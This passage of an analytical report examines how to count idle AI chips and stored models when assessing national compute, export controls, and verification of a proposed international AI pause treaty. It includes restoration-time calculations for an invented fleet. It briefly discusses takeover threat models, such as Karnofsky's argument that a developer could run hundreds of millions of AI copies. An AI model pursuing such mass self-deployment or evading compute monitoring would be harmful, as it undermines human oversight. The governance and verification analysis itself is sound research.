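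Dwarkesh Patel objected to the idea of a threshold. He argued that more compute lets a country reach a given capability sooner and then run more copies of the model, and that a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. In his view, the American lead had given companies some time to repair their software before China had a comparable model. Huang agreed that the United States should be first, but didn't accept that selling chips to China would put this at risk.

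Both could be right, because they were answering different questions. Huang may well be correct that China has enough chips to train one model like Mythos, but we can infer little from that about how soon China could do it or how widely it could use the model.

### ChinaTalk's two countries

A week later, ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replied that a total does not reflect the quality of the chips. It rejected Huang's point that China makes 60 percent of the world's mainstream chips, since most of these go into products such as cars and washing machines. It calculated that matching 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips would take about two billion car microcontrollers.

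ChinaTalk then imagined two countries with the same total.

| | Nvidiana | Huaweiopolis |
|---|---|---|
| Best chips | 300,000, in a few large sites | 50,000, scattered |
| Middle tier | 600,000 | 450,000 |
| Older or weaker chips | 650,000 | About 6.5 million |
| All chips | 1.55 million | About 7 million |
| Total in H100e | 2 million | 2 million |

ChinaTalk says that only Nvidiana could train and serve the next generation of leading models. Huaweiopolis has to spread each job over more chips, which then spend more time waiting for one another, and its chips have slower memory. The newest chips can also double their speed by using 4-bit numbers, a gain that a count based on 8-bit numbers leaves out.

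The networking argument is strong, especially for training, but the memory argument is weaker than it looks. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put Huawei's 910C chip at a third of the B200's 16-bit speed and 40 percent of its memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can read its own memory). Three 910Cs therefore match one B200 in speed and have about 20 percent more memory bandwidth. Most of Huaweiopolis's weaker chips are also types like Nvidia's H20, which ChinaTalk had called arguably better than an H100 for running finished models. Huaweiopolis would have serious trouble with a giant training run, but it might serve existing models quite well. ChinaTalk concedes that total compute matters for spreading AI through an economy.

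Huang's idea of using more chips works for a single machine. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 outperforms Nvidia's NVL72 rack by combining more than five times as many chips. But if the supply of chips is fixed, a country that puts five times as many into each machine can build only a fifth as many machines.

Concentration matters for the same reason. Suppose the United States has ten times China's compute, as Dwarkesh Patel suggested, and an American laboratory uses 3 percent of its country's total for one training run. A Chinese run of the same size would need 30 percent of China's total. CSIS thinks China could probably match the size of the biggest American clusters for now, while ChinaTalk doubts that competing Chinese companies would pool their chips to that extent. Pooling idle chips would be easier because nobody would have to give up a running service, but it would help only if the chips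 were good enough and close enough together.

### Overbuilt capacity and old chips

*Abundant electricity isn't enough*, published on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, The Strategist, takes the criticism of totals further by arguing that China's building boom produced capacity but not operational strength. Local officials competed for investment and prestige, and Shaanxi province built 22 large data centres partly in the hope of joining the national programme. Many remote sites were far from customers and lacked fibre-optic cables and skilled staff. Some data centres in western China use only 20 to 30 percent of their capacity, while the official goal is more than 60 percent. The article warns that many of these sites could become stranded assets.

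This is a good argument against counting such sites at full value today. But it groups together problems that would take very different amounts of time to solve in an emergency. A shortage of customers wouldn't stop a government from using the chips for training. Laying cables or finding engineers would take longer, and incompatible chips may never work well together.

Figures from 2024 show that total idle computing time can far exceed what is usable. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* cites an estimate that Chinese AI data centres supplied 1.7 billion chip-hours in the first half of that year, of which customers used 560 million. The unused hours were about 400 times what DeepSeek needed to train its V3 model. Nobody could have used them to train 400 such models, because many of the chips were weaker than DeepSeek's or sat in small, badly connected clusters. A handful of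 models would have been more realistic, though that is enough for some purposes.

Some experts quoted in the same article expected the surplus to disappear by mid-2025. In November 2026, The Straits Times reported that China's main chip manufacturer was at 98 percent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips. The shortage is a stronger reason to fix the badly built sites, but it doesn't prove that anyone has found a use for them.

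Another objection is that idle assets lose value with age. They do lose value relative to newer assets, since a stored chip makes up a shrinking share of the world's compute. However, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis has discussed why an H100 is worth more now than three years ago. One plausible reason is that the same chip can now run much better models. Huang made the related point that better algorithms can deliver tenfold gains. If so, reaching a fixed capability takes less compute over time, and an old chip becomes more useful for reaching it. An old model doesn't benefit in this way unless somebody improves it.

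### One chip, two users

Double counting is the easiest objection to remedy. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies rent about a million H100e abroad, which can end up in both a Chinese total and an American one. CSIS avoided a similar error by adding nothing for China's domestic cloud companies, whose chips it had already counted, though it left out foreign clouds.

It is better to assign each chip to one owner in the main total and report rented access separately, without adding the two. The ownership figure matters more in a crisis, when an owner or its government may end a rental. In *Jensen Out, MATCH Act In?*, Schneider, Patel and Nanos discuss renting to Chinese firms as a possible "kill switch" for this reason.

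The United States began to use that power in November 2026, with a new rule based on who uses the chips. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control agency, says the rule will stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a licence is required if a data centre gives a company based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, close to the 750 given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

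Installed chips can fall under the rule later if the data centre changes how it uses them. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, had projected that the compute Chinese firms could rent abroad would grow from about one million H100e at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. Any of this compute that the rule keeps from Chinese firms will still exist, and its owners can rent it to someone else. Nanos and colleagues report that some operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips instead.

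A company can also double-count chips in its own estimates, for example by listing its evening reserve both as inference capacity and as compute available for training. Similarly, ten stored models that would all run on the same free chips can't run at full scale at the same time.

### What each mistake costs

The fourth premise says that missing an asset is worse than including one wrongly. Suppose that missing a real asset costs M and including a useless one costs I. If the probability that the asset is usable is p, including it makes sense when

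p × M > (1 − p) × I, or p > I / (I + M)

If missing a usable asset would do four times as much harm as including an unusable one, the assessor should include anything with more than a 20 percent chance of being usable. If the two mistakes would do equal harm, the chance has to be above 50 percent. Missing an unreleased model that can break into most software would probably do much more harm than wrongly including it. For a crate of ten-year-old chips, either mistake would do little harm, and checking the chips may take more effort than avoiding a mistake is worth.

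Whether a high estimate is the cautious one depends on the decision, as the dispute over China shows, though analysts often treat it as cautious regardless. In December 2025, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) challenged the decision to approve H200 sales to China. His letter cited a report that White House officials had been impressed by CloudMatrix and had considered estimates that Huawei could make "a few million" 910C chips in 2026. At its first-half pace, Huawei would ship about 1.1 million AI chips of all kinds that year, so those estimates now look too high. If officials believed them, the overestimate made selling chips to a rival seem less harmful. This is the same logic as Huang's, although the chairman supports export controls and the decision may have had other reasons.

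The same claims can also cause alarm. TechRadar's *They have ghost cities, they have ghost data centers too* presented Huang's interview as a warning about the threat from China, although he was arguing for more trade.

Overestimating a rival's compute can also intensify a race. In an earlier letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) called for an "overwhelming and ever-widening gap" in compute between the two countries. If American planners wanted ten times whatever China could use, wrongly counting one million idle H100e in China would seem to justify ten million more in America, which is half of all the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Chinese planners could similarly conclude that they need more compute if they counted the idle chips in Amazon's warehouses.

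Leaving idle assets out is a poor way to prevent this, since a government that later discovers a large hidden stock may overreact. It would help more to state beside each idle total what the chips lack, as the better Soviet estimates did for understrength divisions. "One million H100e, of which 700,000 have no fast network" is more accurate and less frightening than "one million H100e".

### What a counting rule rewards

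Owners will respond to a count once it has consequences. Suppose a rule limits each company to 100,000 H100e, and one company owns 150,000. If the rule counts only running chips, the company can switch off 50,000, keep them in good condition, and switch them back on whenever it wants to exceed the limit by half. It could even buy more. If the rule counts every chip in full, the company has to sell or destroy 50,000, because switching them off doesn't lower its count. A company already at the limit then has no reason to turn off chips voluntarily, even if that would reassure everyone else.

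China has experience with incentives to own chips and incentives to use them. When owning chips was enough to attract money and prestige, companies and local governments bought chips they lacked the skills to use. An Alibaba research director, quoted in ChinaTalk's article on the surplus, describes "fake" clusters of 10,000 chips that are spread over several sites. Beijing now wants data centres to use at least 60 percent of their capacity, and discourages large new ones in cities where existing sites are below 50 percent. However, an operator could meet the 60 percent target by running pointless jobs. The city of Dezhou chose a requirement that is harder to fake. The contractor for one project must operate it for at least five years and earn a minimum revenue from its computing power.

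The House committee's August 2025 letter proposed limiting China's compute to 10 percent of America's, counting all the chips China makes and all those sold to it. As described, the rule would not deduct broken chips, so China would gain nothing by retiring any. If the American total included idle chips, every 100,000 H100e that Amazon left in a warehouse would let China have another 10,000. By Epoch AI's estimates, China already had about 14 percent as much compute as America. According to ChinaTalk, the chairman's later bill dropped the cap and limits each chip sold to 110 percent of the performance of the best chip China can make at scale.

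The incentives are slightly different for models, because a developer can easily claim to have deleted one but would struggle to prove it. A rule that ignores stored models lets a developer take a risky model offline just before the count and reload it the next day. A rule that counts them in full gives honest developers a reason to delete models that researchers may need later, and a dishonest developer can still report a deletion and keep a copy.

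## How can restoration time be built into an estimate?

Counting every idle chip in full, or not at all, gives the same total whether the assessment covers the next month or the next two years. An assessor can instead estimate how much computation each group of chips could finish before a stated deadline. The method below is an illustration using an invented fleet, not an established standard.

### A formula and a fleet

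For one group of chips, the computation available by the deadline is

C = N × p × H × U × (T − t)

If the chips would not be ready by the deadline, C is zero. The terms are:

- N, the number of chips in the group, in H100e;
- p, the probability that a chip can be restored at all, or the share of a large group that can be;
- H, the peak speed of one H100e, in operations a second;
- U, utilisation as a share of peak speed, once the chip is working;
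- T, the time from the decision to restore the chips until the deadline, in seconds;
- t, the group's restoration time, also in seconds.

This is the European Commission's formula for a training run, changed to include the chance that restoration fails and to count only the time left after restoration.

Suppose a company owns one million H100e, of which only 400,000 are working. H is 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, rounded up from the 8-bit speed in Epoch AI's definition of the unit. U is 40 percent, the share Dean (2025) assumed when projecting the growth of a leading company's compute in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario AI 2027. Each working chip then does about 6.9 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. Another 300,000 chips are idle and need 14 days to restart, so they can work for 76 days before day 90 and do about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations.

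| Group | Restoration time | By day 90 | By day 365 | By day 730 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 working | None | 2.5 | 10.1 | 20.2 |
| 300,000 installed but idle | 14 days | 1.6 | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| 200,000 without power | 540 days | 0 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 100,000 broken, half of them repairable | 180 days | 0 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Whole fleet (10²⁷ operations) | | 4.1 | 18.0 | 39.6 |

By day 90, the chips that were not working at the start add 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations to the working chips' 2.5 × 10²⁷. By day 730, they add about 1.9 × 10²⁸ to 2.0 × 10²⁸, nearly doubling the total. Most of the added compute comes from the chips that needed only 14 days to restore. The 50,000 repaired chips contribute almost three-quarters as much as the 200,000 that wait for power, because they work for 550 days rather than 190.

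By the same method, a group counts as N × p × (1 − t/T) working chips over the period. The million chips therefore count as about 653,000 in a 90-day assessment, 714,000 in a one-year assessment and 784,000 in a two-year assessment.

All these totals are in 8-bit operations and would be roughly half as large in a 16-bit format.

### What happens when a restoration time is wrong

If the idle chips take 60 days to restore instead of 14, perhaps because the owner has to retest their network, their total contribution is about 61 percent lower by day 90 but only 6 percent lower by day 730. A six-week error in restoration time therefore matters much more for a quarterly estimate than for a two-year one.

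An error in the estimated restoration time matters most for chips due back shortly before the deadline. In the two-year estimate, these are the chips waiting for power. If the electricity arrives after 270 days instead of 540, their contribution rises from 2.6 × 10²⁷ to 6.4 × 10²⁷ operations. If it takes 720 days, they contribute only about 0.1 × 10²⁷.

Using an average restoration time can also hide the possibility that chips will start working much sooner. Suppose the electricity is equally likely to take 180 days or 900. With the average wait of 540 days, these chips would do nothing in the first year. But in the faster case they would work for 185 days of that year, so their expected contribution for the year is 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. It is better to calculate the result for each plausible time and then average the results than to average the times first.

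The meaning of the probability p also depends on whether the chips share a fault. If 100,000 broken chips have unrelated faults and each has a one-half probability of repair, about 50,000 will return. If 200,000 chips all depend on one grid connection that has a one-half probability of repair, either all of them will return or none will. The expected number, 100,000, matches neither result, so the assessor should show both possible outcomes.

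Chips also tend to return gradually, but this makes little difference if the estimate uses the right average return time. If the idle chips came back at an even rate over 28 days, the total computation done by day 28, or by any later date, would be the same as if they had all returned on day 14. The owner may also be able to start a large job before the last chip returns. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how a recent AI model was trained, engineers used five different arrangements of the training chips over the course of the run without losing its state.

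### Limits that groups share

Adding the groups together assumes that restoring one does not slow down another. The groups often need the same electricity, engineers or spare parts, in which case the sum is too high.

Dean projected that data centres would need about 700 watts for each H100e in 2026. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.74 million H100e comes to about 1,100 watts each. At these rates, the 200,000 chips without power would need between 140 and 220 megawatts.

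If the company has already given the broken chips' electricity to other machines, the repaired chips also have to wait for new supply. If that supply arrives on day 540 with room for 200,000 chips, the company will have 250,000 ready and must leave 50,000 switched off. Together the two groups will do 2.6 × 10²⁷ operations by day 730, not the 4.5 × 10²⁷ in the table, and the repairs will not have increased the total.

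Sharing can also help the owner. If the broken chips' racks still have power, the company could replace all 100,000 broken chips with crated ones. If this took 60 days, the replacements would do 4.6 × 10²⁷ operations by day 730, slightly more than the table's total for the repaired chips and all the chips without power. Estimating each group separately would leave out this option.

The order of work matters when one team of engineers has to both restart idle chips and repair broken ones. If the team restarts the idle chips first, the repairs finish two weeks late, and the repaired chips lose less than 3 percent of their contribution by day 730. If it does the repairs first, 300,000 idle chips stay off until day 194, so they contribute nothing by day 90. A sensible owner would restart the idle chips first, since that restores about 21,000 chips per day of work, compared with fewer than 300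 for the repairs.

An assessor can list how much electricity, staff time and equipment the owner will have at each date, then count no more chips than the scarcest of these can support.

### Chips and models together

The formula measures computation, but an owner of chips also needs a strong model to run on them. An owner who already has the weights can save months of training, though weights are unusable without chips. In the interview *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* (2023), the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that software can be copied freely, whereas how much someone spends on hardware matters.

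By day 90, the invented fleet's idle chips could supply 22.8 million H100e-days, enough to train about 21 models like Beam. Beam's pre-training took 21.9 days on 6,144 Nvidia GB300s, and the reinforcement learning that followed took about four weeks on about 10,500. At 2.5 H100e for each GB300, the two stages used around 1.07 million H100e-days.

However, they could not train one such model 21 times faster, because each step of a training run depends on the one before, and adding chips makes it harder to keep them all busy. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note that training runs can now take three months or more, and list this among the factors that could limit how fast AI progress accelerates.

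For a stored model, the ready date is the later of two dates: when the chips work and when the model is loaded. Loading usually takes hours and can overlap with work on the chips. Training cannot begin until the chips work, so its length has to be added to their restoration time. For the 300,000 idle chips, this gives:

| What the owner has besides the chips | First day of use | Days of use by day 90 |
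|---|---|---|
| A strong finished model | 14 | 76 |
| A base model that needs four weeks of reinforcement learning | 42 | 48 |
| No model, but the means to train one like Beam | 64 | 26 |
| No model, and a plan that needs three months of training | 104 | 0 |

These dates leave out preparing the data, testing and any failed attempts, so an owner starting from nothing would probably take longer.

The second row also helps with valuing a stored base model, such as GPT-6.1 Astra's. Already having the base model would have saved Beam's developer 22 of the 50 days of training but less than a third of the chip time, because reinforcement learning used more than twice as much chip time as pre-training. Most of the reinforcement learning chips were running the model rather than updating it, and the report gives a ratio of 3.9 to 5.4 inference chips for each training chip.

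For each date, the assessor should name the best model the owner could use and estimate how many copies of it the available chips could run, rather than report separate totals such as "one million chips and twelve stored models."

### From chips to copies

An early and influential calculation of this kind appeared in Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). Karnofsky argued that AI systems would not need superhuman ability to be dangerous, because a developer could run so many of them. He assumed that training the first human-level system would take 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ FLOP a second:

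10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The computation used for training would therefore be enough to run 300 million copies for a year each. If training took a year, the same chips could run all 300 million at once. If it took three months, they could run more than a billion at once, but only for three months.

The argument depends on chips becoming available when training ends. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this an "overhang of servers". Its author finds Karnofsky's conclusion plausible but doubts that it needs such large numbers.

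The 300 million figure also depends on an enormous training run of 10³⁰ operations, which would take the hypothetical fleet about 42 years even with all 950,000 usable chips working. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the same kind of argument with smaller numbers in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects the resources used to train a powerful model to be able to run millions of instances, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

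A more recent method starts from the text that models produce. Models read and write text in pieces called tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, goes through these steps:

1. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100e for running models, enough for around 10²⁵ operations a day.
2. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations for each token, which allows roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. After combining this with usage data, Epoch AI settled on a median of 19 trillion.
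3. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. On that basis, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 80 million workers.
4. On software tasks, however, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. That lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers.

Epoch AI's combined median was 7 million worker equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The figure covers only tasks that the model can already do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees.

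Epoch AI also tried the older approach of dividing a company's computing power by that of a human brain, which it put at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. This gave only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI calls the gap between the two estimates 500-fold, but the figures it reports give a gap of about 70-fold.

Chan and colleagues updated the token method in September 2026. They estimated that OpenAI could generate about 10¹³ tokens a day and that a model needs about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. At that rate, the models could do the work of 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. This estimate assumes that expert-level systems will need about as much computation to run as today's systems. The first model to match top researchers might need far more for each task, in which case its developer could run far fewer copies.

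The same methods give these numbers for the invented fleet:

| Basis | 400,000 working chips | 700,000 after the idle ones restart |
|---|---|---|
| Brain comparison, 10¹⁵ operations a second | 320,000 | 560,000 |
| Karnofsky's running cost, 10¹⁴ operations a second | 3.2 million | 5.6 million |
| Epoch AI's median, about 15 workers per H100e | 5.8 million | 10.2 million |

The first two rows use 40 percent utilisation, which is high for running models; Epoch AI assumed 5 to 30 percent. The choice of method changes the answer 18-fold, while restarting the idle chips adds 75 percent. A thief who ran a stolen model on 16 H100s would have about 230 workers by Epoch AI's median, and probably fewer in practice, since small systems are less efficient.

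The number of copies also depends on how much text each one processes at once. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled a large open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, running on all 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025. With requests of 8,000 tokens, the chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second. With requests of 128,000 tokens, which are closer to long programming jobs, they could produce only 500 million. If each user expects 35 tokens a second, as Epoch AI assumed, the number of simultaneous users the chips could serve falls from about 570 million to 14 million. Long requests use more memory and more of the chips' capacity to move data, and a count in H100e leaves out both.

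Running copies faster also reduces how many can run at once. Dean estimated that 1,000 hypothetical chips designed for inference could run either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. The faster copies would produce only about a fifteenth as much text in total. An assessor therefore shouldn't combine the largest number of copies with the highest speed, because no fleet could achieve both at once.

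Using every chip to run copies might not be the best choice. Copies doing AI research would also need compute for their experiments. Dean expected a leading company in late 2027 to spend 6 percent of its compute on running AI researchers and 35 percent on experiments. If 6 percent of the invented fleet's working chips ran AI researchers, the fleet could run about 350,000 researchers using Epoch AI's median, compared with 5.8 million if every working chip ran them.

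*Counting AGIs* notes that thousands to tens of thousands of human researchers have driven recent AI progress, and argues that a similar number of human-level AI workers should speed it up substantially. It also warns that progress could stall at around human level. By this standard, the working chips alone may be enough to speed up progress, and the idle ones would matter less than whether the owner had a model good enough to do the work.

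### Warning time and response time

Restoration time shows when an owner could use an asset. To judge whether anyone else would have time to react, the assessor also needs to compare the warning time with the response time, which is how long a defender needs to make the capability less dangerous.

Suppose a defender needs 90 days. The dates of the first signs below are invented, like the fleet.

| Asset | Usable on | First sign on | Warning | Enough for a 90-day response? |
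|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle chips and a stored model | Day 14 | Day 12, when power use rises | 2 days | No |
| Idle chips with no model | Day 64 | Day 12, when power use rises | 52 days | No |
| Broken chips and a stored model | Day 180 | Day 150, from orders for parts | 30 days | No |
| Chips without power and a stored model | Day 540 | Day 60, when construction starts | 480 days | Yes |

The broken chips take much longer to restore than the idle chips with no model, but outsiders get less warning because they can't see most of the repairs. If the owner of the idle chips has a stored model, outsiders get 50 days less warning, because the owner can skip a training run they might have noticed.

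As War on the Rocks observes, data centres and their power sources are visible, and states could agree that identified sites must produce logs of their use. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, proposes a monitoring network that would use data from power grids, chip exports and cloud services. An unusual pattern in these data could prompt an inspection.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) argues that warning signs should ideally be early and reliable. These aims conflict when a sign is ambiguous. For example, a rise in power use at a data centre may mean that the owner is restarting chips for a secret project or that it has a new customer. If the defender waits to find out which, it responds later.

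Response time includes the time needed to decide. AMC Insights notes that states have historically avoided formal challenge inspections when a great power backed the suspected violator. It suggests triggering inspections automatically, so that they would not depend on a government being willing to make an accusation. An automatic trigger could save weeks of argument but would also lead to inspections over harmless events.

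The rest of the response depends on the danger. Chan and colleagues argue that in cybersecurity, AI could speed up both attack and defence, though slow organisations may still take time to install fixes. In biology, the defender is at a greater disadvantage. AI might help design a vaccine quickly, but people still have to manufacture and administer it, while a virus spreads by itself.

Limiting other people's training runs takes preparation too. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers which technical measures governments could securely put in place with a year's lead time. Removing the fast connections between chips or limiting the data that passes between them would be feasible, but regularly clearing the chips' memory might be impractical. A government that began preparing only when idle chips restarted might therefore not have these tools until long after it needed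 them.

Chips that are already running other work can give the least warning before they are switched to AI research, because their power use might hardly change. *Plan A*, a list of research suggestions connected with a proposed international agreement, relays a criticism by Tom Davidson, who calls compute that rules keep away from AI research "dry tinder" because its owners could quickly redirect it if the rules broke down.

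If the warning time is longer than the response time, the defender can leave an idle asset out of its estimate of the immediate threat and watch for signs of restoration. If the warning time is shorter, the defender has to prepare in advance, almost as if the asset were already in use. For the invented fleet, that means planning now for 700,000 working chips if the owner has a strong stored model, even though only 400,000 are running.

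### A range for each date

Epoch AI's estimates of developers' compute already include a date and a range. For the end of 2025, its median estimate for SpaceXAI is 615,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval from 551,000 to 700,000. Its median for Meta's AI laboratory is 996,000, but the interval runs from 606,000 to 1.64 million, so Meta's laboratory may have had less compute than SpaceXAI, which the medians alone would not show. An estimate that includes idle assets should also cover future dates, with a range for each.

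For the invented fleet, a low case might assume that the owner needs 60 days to bring the idle chips into use and 900 days to get electricity, and can repair a quarter of the broken chips in a year. A high case might assume 3 days for the idle chips, 270 days for electricity, and repairs to three-quarters of the broken chips in 90 days.

| Computation done by | Working chips only | Low | Central | High |
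|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 90 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Day 365 | 10.1 | 16.4 | 18.0 | 20.3 |
| Day 730 (all in 10²⁷ operations) | 20.2 | 34.7 | 39.6 | 44.9 |

At day 90 the central figure is much closer to the high one than to the low one, because the idle chips cannot restart much sooner than 14 days but could easily take longer. Even the low case is well above the total for working chips alone, so leaving out the idle chips would be a mistake at every date in the table.

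The low figure combines several unfavourable assumptions and the high figure several favourable ones, so the range between them is not a 90 percent interval. Both use a utilisation of 40 percent. Every figure in the table, including those for the working chips, would fall by a quarter at 30 percent utilisation and rise by a quarter at 50 percent.

The report should also give the number of chips running on each date, because total computation and the number of copies that can run at once grow at different rates. In the central case, 950,000 chips are running on day 730, almost 2.4 times as many as at the start, so the company could run about 2.4 times as many copies. Over the two years, however, the fleet would have done only about twice as much computation as the original working chips would have done alone.

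An entry for one date might read: "Day 90: 700,000 H100e running and 3.1 to 4.3 × 10²⁷ operations done, in 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilisation. The idle chips restart in 3 to 60 days, based on the owner's last test. The best available model is a stored one that the owner last loaded in March. Warning could be as short as two days." If the owner then tests 1,000 of the idle chips and finds that a tenth do not start, the assessor can change one assumption and recalculate the entry for every date.

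## What would an agreement to limit or pause AI have to count?

A pause on AI development would leave the chips and the weights of every previously trained model in place, so work could resume. Governments could rely on such an agreement only if they knew how quickly its other members could start again. That depends on these chips and weights, which an ordinary capability assessment might leave out as idle.

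The invented fleet in the previous section had 300,000 idle chips that would take 14 days to restart. Once running, they would need about 70 minutes to do 10²⁴ operations, the most that a draft agreement from 2025 would allow for training a new model. If the agreement ignored those chips because they were off, the other members would have at most two weeks' warning.

### The limits in the 2025 draft

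*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a draft treaty, with commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and a technical body would keep the counts. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

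| What the draft limits | Limit | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Operations to train a new model | 10²² | Inspectors must approve and monitor the run |
| Operations to train a new model | 10²⁴ | Not allowed |
| Operations to train an existing model further | 10²³ | Not allowed |
| Chips at an unmonitored site | 16 H100e, or 1,280 gigabytes of memory | The chips must be at a declared, monitored site |

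These limits are low. The ceiling for new models is a tenth of the EU's threshold, and DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, would already exceed it. The figure is deliberately cautious because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same computation.

They chose the limit on chips to fit the limits on training. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s need about a week to do 10²² operations and two years to do 10²⁴. A set that size cost around $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would own one. The authors expect clusters this small to be hard to find, and say the limit may have to drop to eight chips.

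The memory limit accounts for chips that a count by speed undervalues. Nvidia's H20 counts as only about 0.15 H100e, so an owner could have over 100 of them before reaching 16 H100e. But the original H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, so 14 of them exceed 1,280 gigabytes. The draft also accepts 16-bit speed as a basis for conversion, so a chip without 8-bit arithmetic counts for twice as much as it does under Epoch AI's rule. Both choices would raise China's total relative to America's.

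### Chips that are off, spare or broken

The draft counts chips whether or not they have power. Within 120 days, each member would have to move every cluster above the limit to a declared site and submit a register of the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers. Members would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A single GB300 rack counts as about 180 H100e, so even one of Amazon's crated racks would have to be registered.

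A chip that is switched off still has to be counted. If the technical body cannot confirm that chips are doing only permitted work, the owner has to turn them off, and inspectors or instruments must keep checking that they stay off. An unpowered chip, much like one of Iran's sealed centrifuges, may therefore need as much monitoring as a working one.

Broken, surplus and retired chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction. Owners could not destroy chips without supervision or sell the parts without permission. Under a suggestion in an appendix, governments would buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction, to keep anyone from repairing them and using them at an unmonitored site.

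This is justified even for scrap, because repairing a small share of failed chips could provide enough compute to reach the limit quickly. If 1 percent of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 failed and were scrapped each year, that would be 200,000 H100e a year. Repairing just a tenth of those would yield 20,000 H100e, enough to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 14 hours.

Unlike START, the MIRI draft does not cap the number of items a member may own, so the owner of a broken chip only has to store it and do the paperwork. That makes the strict rule easier to accept. It also means the draft limits what members do with their chips much more tightly than how many they have.

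Idle chips also make it harder for inspectors to count work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which Aaron Scher wrote with Lisa Thiergart before the treaty draft, describes one method in which a data centre records what its chips have done. Inspectors check the record and work out whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a prohibited training run.

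Suppose inspectors review 90 days of records from a site with 10,000 H100s, or 21.6 million available chip-hours. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 281,000 chip-hours at half of peak 8-bit speed, or 1.3 percent of the total. If the owner says that 2 percent of the chips were idle throughout but can't prove it, the unexplained hours are enough for a violation, so the owner has to account for idle chips as carefully as busy ones.

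### A census of existing chips

Some proposals track only new chips, on the grounds that these will soon far outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues reply that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Iran's stored centrifuges posed the same problem on a smaller scale. A census that found 99.5 percent of the 20 million H100e would miss 100,000, which could do 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours. Estimates of chips smuggled into China differ by more than 100,000 H100e, so nobody could confirm a Chinese register to within that number by comparing it with sales.

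The case for counting hardware is that, as the UN's *verification of frontier ai* (2025) argues, advanced AI requires large amounts of computing power, and the equipment is easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking the chips themselves and not just the buildings, for three reasons:

- Several sites can contribute to one training run, so small sites matter, and small sites don't stand out. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes.
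- More than 80 percent of data centre electricity went to work other than AI, by a 2024 estimate. Inspecting every large data centre would mean visiting many sites that have no AI chips, including sensitive government ones.
- Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors can follow new ones from production onwards.

The second reason has probably weakened as AI's share of data centres has grown. A fourth reason, which may be the best, applies to idle compute. A chip in a warehouse isn't in a data centre, so a treaty that listed only data centres would have missed the racks that Amazon could not install.

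Several other proposals would keep some kind of register, but they would treat a stored chip differently.

| Proposal | What it would record | A chip in storage |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit (2023) | Chip supply, and samples of the weights on working chips | Appears only in supply records |
| *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) | Every cutting-edge AI chip, and the machines that make them | Counted, at a declared storage site |
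| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) | Transfers of the most advanced chips | Recorded when it changes hands |
| Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* | Factories, data centres and chips, including chips without built-in controls | Counted if the chip is powerful enough |
| Scher and colleagues | All clusters above 16 H100e | Counted if the group is large enough |

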